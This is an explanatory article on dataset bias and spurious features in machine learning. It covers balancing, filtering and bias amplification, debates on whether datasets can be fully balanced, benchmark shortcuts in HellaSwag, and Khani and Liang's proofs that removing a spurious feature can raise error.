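# Removing or amplifying dataset bias to make trained models robust to distribution shift

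## Dataset bias, and what removing or amplifying it can mean

A dataset bias is a regularity in a collection of labelled data that predicts the label in that data but may not elsewhere. Most photos of cows show grass and most photos of camels show sand, so a program trained on such photos to tell the two animals apart may learn to sort them by the ground they stand on, and so mislabel a cow on a beach. Debiasing is any change to the data or the training meant to stop a model relying on such a regularity. The obvious approach is to remove the bias from the training set. Some researchers instead amplify the bias on purpose, in several ways that have little in common.

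Bias here is a statistical notion, distinct from social bias, the unfair treatment of groups of people, though one can lead to the other. According to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), 22,880 of the 24,267 blond people in the training set of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, are women. A classifier trained on this set to recognise blond hair can learn to use gender as a cue.

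### How a classifier comes to rely on the background

Some made-up numbers show how this happens. Suppose someone collects 1,000 photos: 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 25 camels on grass and 475 camels on sand. The background is a spurious feature, meaning an input feature that carries a dataset bias. The animal's shape is a core feature, one that determines the label in the intended task. In 950 of the photos the background points to the correct label, and these are the bias-aligned examples. In the other 50, the bias-conflicting examples, it points to the wrong one. (Some papers call these "anti-biased" or "minority" examples.)

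Compare two crude classifiers, one that uses only the background and one that uses only the animal's shape. Shape is harder to make out because animals turn away or stand far off, and the shape classifier gets 85% of photos right whatever the background.

| Test photos | Background only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training set | 95% | 85% |
| Background uninformative | 50% | 85% |
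| Relation reversed | 5% | 85% |

The first row is an in-distribution test, with test data from the same distribution as the training data. The other two rows are out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, with test data from a different distribution.

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average error on the training set:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

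Here $x_i$ is a photo, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong answers. The formula weights every photo equally and has no term for shape or background, so it favors the background classifier, which makes five errors per hundred photos, over the shape classifier, which makes fifteen. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, a model given only their predictions would still do best on this training set by ignoring shape, because the classifiers disagree on about 185 of the 1,000 photos and the background classifier is right on about 143 of those.

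Real networks take pixels as input and could in principle learn shape well enough to need no other feature, but often they don't. Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on spurious features where its makers meant it to learn core ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the class. Shape would also have fitted the training images, as would the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. In-distribution tests can't distinguish a network that uses location from one that uses either of these rules.

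Which rule a network learns depends a good deal on which is easier to learn. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images of digits in which colour and digit almost always went together. Networks trained to classify the digit relied on colour, but the correlation did not harm networks trained to classify the colour. Nam, Cha and colleagues argue that dataset bias does harm only when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. A survey by Steinmann and colleagues (2024), *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, reports that models also tend to rely on a clean spurious feature rather than a noisy core feature.

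A large network can memorise the 50 training photos that a background rule gets wrong instead of learning to classify them by shape. Idrissi and colleagues work through a toy case in which a linear model uses the spurious feature for the majority of examples and fits the rest using random noise in their inputs. Once training error reaches zero this way, further training does little to make the model learn the core feature.

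Collecting more photos in the same way would not help either, because the new ones would have the same backgrounds. Part of the problem is that cows really do stand on grass. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish such world-induced correlations from those that sampling creates, as when every photo of one class happens to have a photographer's signature.

Average accuracy hides this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model classifies least accurately. The photo set has four such groups. The background classifier scores 100% on two of them and 0% on the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The shape classifier's is 85% if its error rate is the same in every group. Researchers often measure worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally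 Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photos of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

### Ways of taking the bias out

The most direct method is to delete the feature, for example by masking the background of a photo or painting over it. This requires knowing what the feature is and where it is. The label must also be recoverable from what remains, as it is for cows on grass but not in every case.

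Balancing means adding, dropping or reweighting examples until the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. The simplest version cuts every group to the size of the smallest, here 25 photos, which leaves 100 of the 1,000. In those 100, the background predicts the label correctly half the time and shape still does so 85% of the time. Standard training therefore now favours shape, but 100 photos is a small set to learn shape from. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 photos and counts each bias-conflicting one 19 times, since 19 × 25 = 475. This gives the groups equal total weight, but the set still contains only 25 different cows on sand, which the model can memorise.

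Adding counterexamples avoids the loss. Another 450 cows on sand and 450 camels on grass would balance the set at 1,900 photos, if anyone can find them or make them convincingly by pasting animals onto new backgrounds. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) describe a version of this in VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images, where each question gained a second image with a different answer.

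Filtering easy examples requires no list of spurious features. A model attempts every example, and the dataset's builders remove the ones it solves easily, on the theory that a shortcut made them easy. This can reverse the bias instead of removing it. If the builders drop every photo that the background classifier gets right, only the 50 bias-conflicting ones remain. Every cow then stands on sand, and the bias is as strong as it could be in the opposite direction. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) raise the same worry about text in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Removing all contradictions that contain "no" from a set of labelled sentence pairs makes "no" a sign of the other labels.

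Some debiasing methods change the training objective instead of the dataset. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues study, replaces the average loss with the loss on the group on which the model currently performs worst. It needs a group label for every training example.

### Four practices that sound like "more bias"

Bias amplification means deliberately strengthening a dataset bias, either in a training set or in a model. It matters a great deal which of the two is made more biased, and for what purpose.

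Training on more biased data can be a hard test of a model's robustness. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, propose removing the bias-conflicting examples they can identify from the training set and the bias-aligned ones from the test set. With the animal photos, a model would train on the 950 usual pictures and be tested only on cows on sand and camels on grass. To do well, it would have to learn to use shape from training data in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. Reif and Schwartz propose this for evaluation and say explicitly that they do not suggest collecting biased data for new datasets.

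Developers can also amplify bias in a helper model, a second model trained to rely on the bias so that they can steer the main model away from it. Nam and colleagues train a helper with a loss that favours examples that are already easy for it. The photos it then gets wrong are likely to be bias-conflicting, so they get more weight when the main model is trained. This kind of amplification doesn't require changing the dataset, but some methods do change it. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) proposes removing bias-conflicting examples from the helper's training data, so that the helper becomes more biased and the main model less so.

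With language models, developers can state the bias in the training prompt. During fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset, they might include a sentence in every prompt saying that the animal always matches the ground. This changes the context around the examples but leaves the examples as biased as before. Developers then omit the sentence at test time, hoping the model has learned to use the shortcut only when the sentence is present.

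All of these schemes aim for a final model that does not use the background. Another possible aim is a final model that still uses the spurious feature, but in a controlled way. A feature is stable if its relation to the label stays the same from one setting to another, and unstable if that relation changes. Background is unstable across continents, but it may predict the label very well within any one region, so a model that could adjust to each region would gain by exploiting this bias without amplifying it.

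We can learn little about one of these practices from evidence about another. For example, a poor score on a test split with amplified bias is not a reason to avoid training a biased helper model, nor does the success of a helper model justify collecting more biased data.

### What makes a feature spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, but machine learning researchers mostly mean something else. Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed 287 papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that 12 (4%) gave a causal reason for calling a correlation spurious. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to other data. The second, given in 104, was that the feature is irrelevant to the task. Other reasons were that a human would not use the feature or that using it does harm. A paper could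 give more than one reason.

Such definitions can differ widely, as the word "not" shows. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Paid crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the standard datasets, and a quick way to write a contradiction is to negate something. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of a worker who was shown a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." According to Idrissi and colleagues, contradictions make up a third of all pairs in the large dataset MultiNLI, but 76.1% of the pairs whose hypothesis contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing".

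Under the causal definition, a feature is spurious if it does not affect the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) pairs the premise that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow." Removing "not" eliminates the contradiction, so the word affects the label and is not spurious. A director's name in a film review is a clearer case of a spurious feature, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name does not change the verdict on the film.

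A second definition counts a feature as spurious when it correlates with the label for no good reason. The word "cat" fits this definition because it correlates with contradiction in another inference dataset, probably because so many of the underlying photos show dogs. The word "not" is harder to classify, since English speakers normally use negation to contradict each other, but hurried workers also use it to fill a quota. Schwartz and Stanovsky use "not" to show that the definition is partly subjective.

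If spurious means "does not generalise", the answer changes again, and "not" is spurious. The strength of the link between "not" and "contradiction" depends on the habits of one group of workers, and a model that predicts "contradiction" whenever the input contains a negation will fail on text that other people wrote for other purposes.

Joshi and colleagues try to clarify this with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that inserting the feature where it was absent would produce the label. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, and since they define spuriousness as 1 − PS, the word counts as spurious even though it has a causal effect. The distinction matters for debiasing because deleting the director's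 name does no harm, whereas deleting "not" can leave a pair of sentences that no reader could label. Balancing does less damage because it breaks the link between the word alone and the label but leaves the word in place for the model to combine with others.

The definitions also disagree in the other direction, because a correlation can be spurious in the statistician's sense yet stable and useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon, though neither causes the other.

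Word counts alone cannot show which correlations in a dataset will make a model less robust. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines simple reviews in which the pizza is or isn't delicious, or is or isn't disappointing. If negated sentences make up exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, then neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the verdict by itself, although changing either word reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations threaten robustness, which seems right, though some researchers treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. For a model that must handle distribution shift, the decision should depend on whether a feature's relation to the label will hold in the new data.

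### Robust to which test?

Which classifier is better depends on where it will be used. Let $p$ be the share of test photos with the usual background. The background classifier has accuracy $p$ and the shape classifier has accuracy 0.85, so the background classifier is better when $p$ is above 0.85. It is the better choice for sorting next month's photos from the same farms and deserts, but probably not for photos from other continents.

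Sagawa and colleagues put the choice into the objective itself. They write $\mathcal{Q}$ for the set of test distributions on which the model has to do well, and look for the parameters $\theta$ that make the worst expected loss over that set as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible mixture of the four photo groups, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group the model handles worst. Worst-group accuracy is therefore accuracy on a fairly extreme test set, such as one containing only cows on sand. By that measure the shape classifier is more robust, with 85% accuracy against the background classifier's 0%. If the user is instead confident that $p$ will stay between 0.9 and 1, the background classifier is more robust over that range, even though it ignores the animal,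 because its accuracy is at least 90% while the shape classifier's is still 85%.

No model can do well on every distribution, because any correlation fails to hold in some distribution. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely say which distributions they mean. Even which features count as core or spurious depends on the task. A biologist sorting the same 1,000 photos by habitat would treat the background as the core feature and worry about a model that relied on the cows.

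## Arguments that no dataset can be fully balanced

The animal photos have one spurious feature, which is obvious to anyone who looks at them. A large collection of sentences contains thousands of words, any of which might predict the label a little. Researchers disagree about whether it is possible or desirable to balance them all.

### A dataset in which no word predicts the label

The strictest standard comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They start from the claim that no single word should carry information about the label in a language task, because context can always reverse what the word suggests. "Amazing" mostly turns up in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also turn up in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They therefore treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, and they call a task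 without any such correlation a competency problem. If $x_i$ is the presence of a word and $Y$ the set of labels, the condition is

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\quad\text{for every word } i \text{ and every label } y$$

With two labels, half of the reviews containing "amazing" would have to be negative, and half of those containing "dreadful" would have to be positive.

Gardner and colleagues model the bias that writers introduce as a kind of rejection. A writer draws a sentence from a perfectly balanced distribution. If it combines "amazing" with a negative label, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and draws another. Among the surviving sentences with "amazing", the share with a positive label is $1/(2-r)$. If $r=0.1$, this share is 52.6%, which can't reliably be distinguished from 50% in 100 such sentences but is more than five standard errors away from it in 10,000. Larger datasets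 therefore contain more detectable correlations. Collecting more sentences in the same way doesn't change the strength of these correlations, but it gives a model more evidence from which to learn them.

Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI, a natural language inference dataset whose premises describe photographs. Many words failed it, including "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label. They then gave a model trained on SNLI only one word as input. The 50 words most strongly associated with entailment raised the model's probability for that label by 14.7 percentage points more than the 50 words with the weakest association. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the figure may not describe how the model treats those words in a sentence.

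### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

Schwartz and Stanovsky extend this premise to pairs of words. They argue that if context can reverse the meaning of a word, more context can reverse the meaning of a pair, so pairs should count as spurious too. They illustrate this with a tiny sentiment dataset.

| Set | Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | positive |
| Training | very bad | negative |
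| Training | not good | negative |
| Training | not bad | positive |
| Test | not very good | negative |
| Test | good | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label in the training set, so the set meets the competency condition. A model could fit the set by learning what the words mean, but it could also memorise the four word pairs. A model that memorised the pairs would label "not very good" positive because it contains the positive pair "very good", and it would have to guess the label of "good", which contains none of the pairs.

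The obvious remedy is to balance pairs as well. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the effect of doing so with exclusive or (XOR), a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| Input | Correct label | Label of the copy added to balance pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only the correct labels, neither input predicts the label by itself, but the two together determine it. Once the copies are added, every pair of inputs occurs once with each label, so there is nothing left to learn. Likewise, in any dataset whose longest text has $n$ words, balancing every combination of up to $n$ features removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a good middle ground exists between balancing too little and too much, and whether an algorithm could find it.

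Schwartz and Stanovsky's own sentiment example suggests that balancing can remove some spurious correlations without removing all useful signal. Suppose we add "good" and "not very bad" as positive examples, and "bad" and "not very good" as negative ones. Every word in the eight texts still occurs equally often with each label, and now "very good", "very bad" and "not very" don't predict the label either. "Not good" still predicts a negative label, as it should. This works because the longer texts supply context that reverses the meaning of the shorter ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky assume that nobody can add longer texts once the dataset is balanced. Balancing would also remove all signal only if identical texts had opposite labels, which no dataset builder would do on purpose. However, writing out every variant, as we can in this four-word example, would be infeasible for SNLI's half a million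 sentence pairs.

### Thousands of words at once

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried something close to full balancing on real data. They weighted the training examples to make the labels as even as possible for every word that occurred at least 100 times, which in SNLI was 3,866 words. The average gap between a word's label distribution and an even one fell from 0.057 to 0.040 in SNLI, and from 0.154 to 0.047 in a dataset of duplicate questions from Quora. In MultiNLI, which started with little bias of this kind, the gap grew.

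They then checked 200 random word pairs in each of the three datasets where the weights had helped, and found that the pairs had become more predictive of the label in all three. In SNLI, the average gap for pairs roughly doubled, from 0.059 to 0.122. Balancing words therefore made the pairs less balanced, while in the toy example it only failed to balance them.

Serrano and colleagues also checked whether models trained on the reweighted data were less biased. They took test examples containing the words most strongly tied to a label and compared accuracy on examples with the word's usual label and examples with a different one. A model without the bias should do equally well on both. For models fine-tuned on SNLI, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was at most about $10^{-23}$ with ordinary training and about $10^{-14}$ after reweighting. These probabilities don't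 measure the size of the bias, but they leave little doubt that it survived reweighting. Small networks trained from scratch also remained biased after reweighting, so pretraining can't be the only cause.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may never be enough. Their experiment supports this for reweighting. As with the 25 cows on sand, reweighting adds no new examples, and only 13 of the 2,381 SNLI training examples that contain "nobody" are not contradictions. The experiment didn't test the effect of adding a few thousand new sentences with "nobody".

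Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing is still useful, because it can remove some spurious correlations and so improve generalisation, and because filtered datasets take fewer resources to train on. Gardner and colleagues provide some evidence that balancing helps generalisation. They examined a subset of SNLI that other researchers had selected because the examples were ambiguous for a model. Models trained on this subset had generalised better than models trained on the full set, and far fewer of the subset's words were associated with a label than in a random sample of the same size. The subset also differs in other ways, such as difficulty, so better balance may not fully explain the improvement.

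### Choosing which correlations to break

Eisenstein agrees that a fully balanced dataset is nearly unattainable, but treats this as a reason to stop aiming for one. He uses a simple grammar to generate reviews of pizza and sushi, with a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how strongly the dish correlates with the sentiment. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each make up $(1+\alpha)/4$ of the total, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each make up $(1-\alpha)/4$. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, then 90% of pizza reviews are positive.

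A dataset builder can fix that by collecting reviews until $\alpha$ is zero, but "delicious" would still predict a positive verdict unless negation were perfectly balanced too. Negation is unbalanced even without any prejudice from annotators, because people call food delicious more often than they say it isn't delicious. Each new rule in the grammar adds another such condition, so Eisenstein expects perfect balance to be "vanishingly rare" in realistic text.

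Eisenstein argues that how often people use particular words tends to change between domains, while the words' meanings mostly stay the same. He therefore suggests that dataset builders concentrate on words like "pizza", which can be replaced with "sushi" without changing whether a review is positive. Reviewers in another city could easily prefer sushi to pizza, but "delicious" would probably still be praise. This approach seems a better guide than the competency condition for making models robust to a change of domain. However, it depends on someone identifying words like "pizza", and many will be missed in a dataset with thousands of correlated words.

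An experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows why the kind of feature matters. They built two balanced versions of MultiNLI, one for a pair of exclamation marks they had added and one for word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. For each feature, they trained a model on examples with one value and tested it on examples with the other. The exclamation marks made little difference. But a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, particularly entailments, although overlap did not predict the label during training. Recognizing low-overlap entailments often requires world knowledge, for instance that someone who lives in northern Canada lives somewhere cold. Joshi and colleagues think that balancing generally helps with both kinds of feature, but that for features like overlap a model also needs more examples of the rare patterns.

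The dispute is partly about the purpose of balancing. Gardner and colleagues grant that relying on the word "amazing" is sensible if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately. They want to remove the word's correlation with positive reviews so that a test can show whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. A balanced test set can serve that purpose even if the training set is unbalanced, though they presume that training data should be balanced too. Schwartz and Stanovsky mostly criticize the balancing of training sets.

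### The race between datasets and models

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue from the history of filtering. Builders filter a dataset until current models do badly on it, developers respond with larger models that do well, and builders then filter harder. The best early model scored 59% on SWAG, a 2018 dataset in which a model chooses the likeliest continuation of a short scene. BERT, a language model from Google, soon reached 86%, close to the human score of 88%. On HellaSwag, the more heavily filtered successor, the top score rose from 47% in 2019 to 93% by 2021. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers and colleagues (2019) had already concluded from the results on SWAG that such benchmarks "cannot be static". This frustration with filtering led Reif and Schwartz to propose amplifying bias in training sets used for evaluation.

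The scores alone can't show that balancing failed, because a stronger model's accuracy would rise whether it had found subtler shortcuts or learned more about everyday events such as washing a dog. For HellaSwag, better evidence now points largely to shortcuts. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the scene from each question and left only the four possible endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices were the same as when the scene was included. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, still chose the right ending about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

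The problem lies in HellaSwag's wrong endings. An early GPT model wrote them, and the dataset's builders kept those that fooled the models of 2019. Chizhov and colleagues checked the whole validation set with a newer model, which found wildly implausible wording among the wrong options in 85% of questions. One ending recommends improving the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". WinoGrande, another filtered dataset, did better. Without the question, the model they tested fell to 50%, which is chance for two options. This is partly because WinoGrande's answers are single words, which leave little room for bad writing. Even with the question, the model scored only 59%.

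HellaSwag is no longer a hard test, but developers still report scores on it, including for the open models Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that the leading models' scores on 29 of them were too close together to tell the models apart reliably. Benchmarks compiled by experts were less prone to this than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues note that close scores can also mean that models have mastered the task, so the 29 benchmarks do not necessarily contain leftover shortcuts.

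### The case that balancing does harm

An incomplete method can still be worth using, so Schwartz and Stanovsky argue separately that balancing is undesirable because it would keep models from learning default assumptions. By one estimate they cite, a text states only 12% of the information it conveys, and readers fill in the rest with whatever is usually true. Someone who hears the question "who is the president of the U.S.?" assumes that it means now, but the answer changes if the speaker adds "in 2019" or if the conversation is about the television series *The West Wing*. A model trained on a dataset that balanced every name against every context would not learn to favor the ordinary answer. The same goes for the assumptions that people like getting presents and that elephants are taller than zebras. All of these assumptions can fail in some context, so they are spurious by a strict standard,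 but understanding language depends on them.

The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it comes from an opinion piece, and Schwartz and Stanovsky don't measure how much default knowledge a model loses when trained on balanced data. They also note that large language models learn a great deal about the world before any fine-tuning, so balancing a fine-tuning set need not erase that knowledge. Defaults can also become outdated. In 2022 they gave Joe Biden as the default for the president, which has been wrong since January 2025.

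They defend letting a model guess from defaults in many cases, but would often prefer that it decline to answer or ask for more context. For example, the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" could come from a delighted viewer or a disappointed one. A model trained on film reviews classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of the words "great" and "surprise".

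Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social bias. Text often links professions with a gender or a race, and a model that falls back on these links when the context doesn't specify either can harm people, for instance in machine translation or loan decisions. They don't want models to have a default in such cases, so they don't object to balancing in principle, though they still expect it to miss some correlations.

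Experiments on features simpler than default knowledge give mixed evidence that balancing does harm. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones in images where the colour of a strip of noise usually indicated the label. Balancing colour against label raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. When they added a green cross whose position was also correlated with the label, and balanced only the colour, worst-group accuracy was only 56%. In *When More is Less*, Compton and colleagues (2023) found that equalising disease rates between two hospitals often, but not always, made a model trained on both better for its worst-served group.

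The drawback of balancing was clearer in a second task, where Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict from the text of Amazon reviews whether readers had found them helpful. They planted a spurious feature by adding one of two meaningless endings to common words. Balancing that feature against the label raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40% on data where the two were unrelated. But on data like its own training set, the balanced model scored 57%, against 66% for a model whose training data had equal numbers of each label but kept the correlation.

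Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing a dataset is not generally equivalent to removing whatever caused the correlation. In the review task, choosing examples by both label and word ending creates a new dependence between the endings and the content that makes a review helpful. They advise against balancing a dataset before working out how its features and label came to be related.

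## Proofs that removing a spurious feature can raise error

Unlike balancing, deletion removes a spurious feature from the data entirely. Models often become less accurate afterward, which researchers had explained in two ways. The remaining features may be too noisy to predict the label alone, or the deletion may have damaged them, as when masking the grass in an image also hides a cow's legs. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that error can rise even when neither explanation applies.

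### Two models that fit the same data

Khani and Liang study linear regression, in which a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Each example is a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, and the target is $y=\theta^{*}\cdot z$, where $\theta^{*}$ lists the true weights. The spurious feature is another weighted sum of the same inputs, $s=\beta^{*}\cdot z$. There is no noise, so $z$ alone determines the target and $s$ adds no information. For instance, $z$ could be the pixels of a photo and $s$ a tag that software computes from them to record the background. Khani and Liang call all of $z$ the core features, which is broader than the usual meaning because $z$ includes the background pixels used to compute the tag.

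The training set has $n < d$ examples, so infinitely many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent finds this solution in linear regression if all weights start at zero. They compare a core model, which receives only $z$, with a full model, which receives both $z$ and $s$.

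Let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the training examples. The matrix $\Pi=Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in directions the training examples cover, and sets the rest to zero. The core model learns the weights $\Pi\theta^{*}$, which are correct in the covered directions and zero in all others. If the full model puts weight $w$ on $s$, it needs only $\Pi\theta^{*}-w\Pi\beta^{*}$ on $z$ to fit the same data. Its squared norm is then

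$$\lVert\Pi\theta^{*}-w\Pi\beta^{*}\rVert^{2}+w^{2}$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w=\frac{\theta^{*\top}\Pi\beta^{*}}{1+\beta^{*\top}\Pi\beta^{*}}$$

The numerator is the dot product of the two weight vectors within the covered directions, so it measures how closely the target and the spurious feature align there. In the denominator, $\beta^{*\top}\Pi\beta^{*}$ is the squared length of the covered part of $\beta^{*}$, and the 1 comes from $w$'s own contribution to the size of the weights. Unless the numerator is zero, the full model uses $s$, only because doing so lets it fit the data with smaller weights.

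### One training example

The smallest case has two inputs, with $\theta^{*}=[2,2]$ and $\beta^{*}=[1,\alpha]$. The only training example is $z=[1,0]$, with $s=1$ and $y=2$. It contains no information about the second weight.

The core model learns $[2,0]$, with a squared norm of 4. The full model can divide the work between the first input and $s$, with a weight of 1 on each, for a squared norm of only 2. Since $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$, its prediction is

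$$z_1+s=2z_1+\alpha z_2$$

so it behaves as if it had learned $[2,\alpha]$. The true second weight is 2, the core model's is 0 and the full model's is effectively $\alpha$. Removing $s$ therefore raises error exactly when $\alpha$ is closer to 2 than 0 is, which means when $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4. At $\alpha=2$ the full model is perfect, while at $\alpha=5$ it does worse than the core model.

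The core model's value of zero is as much an assumption about unfamiliar data as the full model's $\alpha$. Deleting the spurious feature therefore replaces one assumption with another, which can be worse.

### Three inputs, and different effects on different groups

With more inputs, both models can be wrong, but on different weights. Let $\theta^{*}=[2,2,2]$ and $\beta^{*}=[1,2,-2]$, and let the only training example be $[1,0,0]$. The full model again puts a weight of 1 on $s$, so it behaves as if it had learned $[2,2,-2]$. Its second weight is right, but its third is off by 4. The core model learns $[2,0,0]$, so its second and third weights are each off by 2.

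Write $\Sigma_{22}$ and $\Sigma_{33}$ for the average squares of the second and third inputs in the test data, and $\Sigma_{23}$ for the average of their product. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{core: }\ \mathbb{E}[(2z_2+2z_3)^2]=4\Sigma_{22}+8\Sigma_{23}+4\Sigma_{33}$$

$$\text{full: }\ \mathbb{E}[(4z_3)^2]=16\Sigma_{33}$$

Removal lowers error when the core model's error is the smaller one, which simplifies to

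$$\Sigma_{22}+2\Sigma_{23}<3\Sigma_{33}$$

Khani and Liang print a stricter inequality, $3\Sigma_{22}+2\Sigma_{23}\le\Sigma_{33}$, which misses many cases where removal helps. For example, if the two inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, the printed inequality does not hold, but removal still halves the error from 16 to 8.

Removing $s$ can therefore help one group and harm another. It raises error for a group whose members differ mainly in the second input, for whom the model with $s$ was nearly perfect, and lowers error for a group whose members differ mainly in the third.

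### The general condition

Proposition 1, the paper's main result, covers any true weights, training set and test distribution. Subtracting the core model's error from the full model's gives

$$w^{2}A-2wB$$

$$A=\beta^{*\top}(I-\Pi)\Sigma(I-\Pi)\beta^{*},\qquad B=\theta^{*\top}(I-\Pi)\Sigma(I-\Pi)\beta^{*}$$

$\Sigma$ contains the average product of each pair of input variables over the test data, and $I-\Pi$ keeps only the directions that the training examples did not cover. $A$ measures how much the uncovered part of $s$ varies in the test data, and $B$ measures how much it varies together with the uncovered part of the target.

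Removal raises error when this difference is negative, that is, when $w$ lies between 0 and $2B/A$. This requires the target and the spurious feature to be related in the same direction on unfamiliar data as on the training data, and the weight on $s$ to be less than twice the ideal weight, $B/A$. In the smallest case, $B/A$ is $2/\alpha$ and $w$ is 1, so $\alpha$ must again lie between 0 and 4.

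The training set determines $w$ but not $B$, because $B$ depends on the true weights in the directions that the training examples leave out. Predicting whether removal will help therefore requires, as well as the training set, some knowledge of how the target and the spurious feature relate in the data where the model will be used.

### Neither separate inputs nor balanced data are enough

Removing $s$ can raise error even when the target and the spurious feature depend on entirely different inputs, as an animal's identity and its background do. This follows from Corollary 1, which covers any weight vectors $\theta^{*}$ and $\beta^{*}$ with at least four entries, neither a multiple of the other, and any number of training examples below $d-1$. For each such case, Khani and Liang construct a training set and two test sets such that removing $s$ raises error on one test set and lowers it on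 the other. If $\beta^{*}$ is a multiple of $\theta^{*}$, removal never helps.

A further corollary in the appendix shows that removal never raises error if the target and the spurious feature depend on separate inputs and the test inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. Separate inputs make the dot product of $\theta^{*}$ and $\beta^{*}$ zero, so any agreement in the covered directions must come with equal disagreement in the uncovered ones. Ordinary photos don't meet the condition on test inputs because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

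Corollary 2, which concerns balanced data, shows that a condition on the values of $s$ and $y$ cannot guarantee that removing $s$ helps unless it also takes the other inputs into account. In the example below, $\theta^{*}=[1,0,1,0]$ and $\beta^{*}=[1,1,-1,-1]$. The feature $s$ equals 1 throughout, so it cannot predict whether $y$ is 0 or 1, but the full model still gives it a weight of $1/3$.

| Set | $z$ | $s$ | $y$ | Prediction without $s$ | Prediction with $s$ |
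|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | [1, 0, 0, 0] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | [0, 1, 0, 0] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test A | [0, 2, 1, 0] | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Test A | [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Test B | [2, 0, −1, 2] | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5/3 |
| Test B | [1, 1, −1, 2] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

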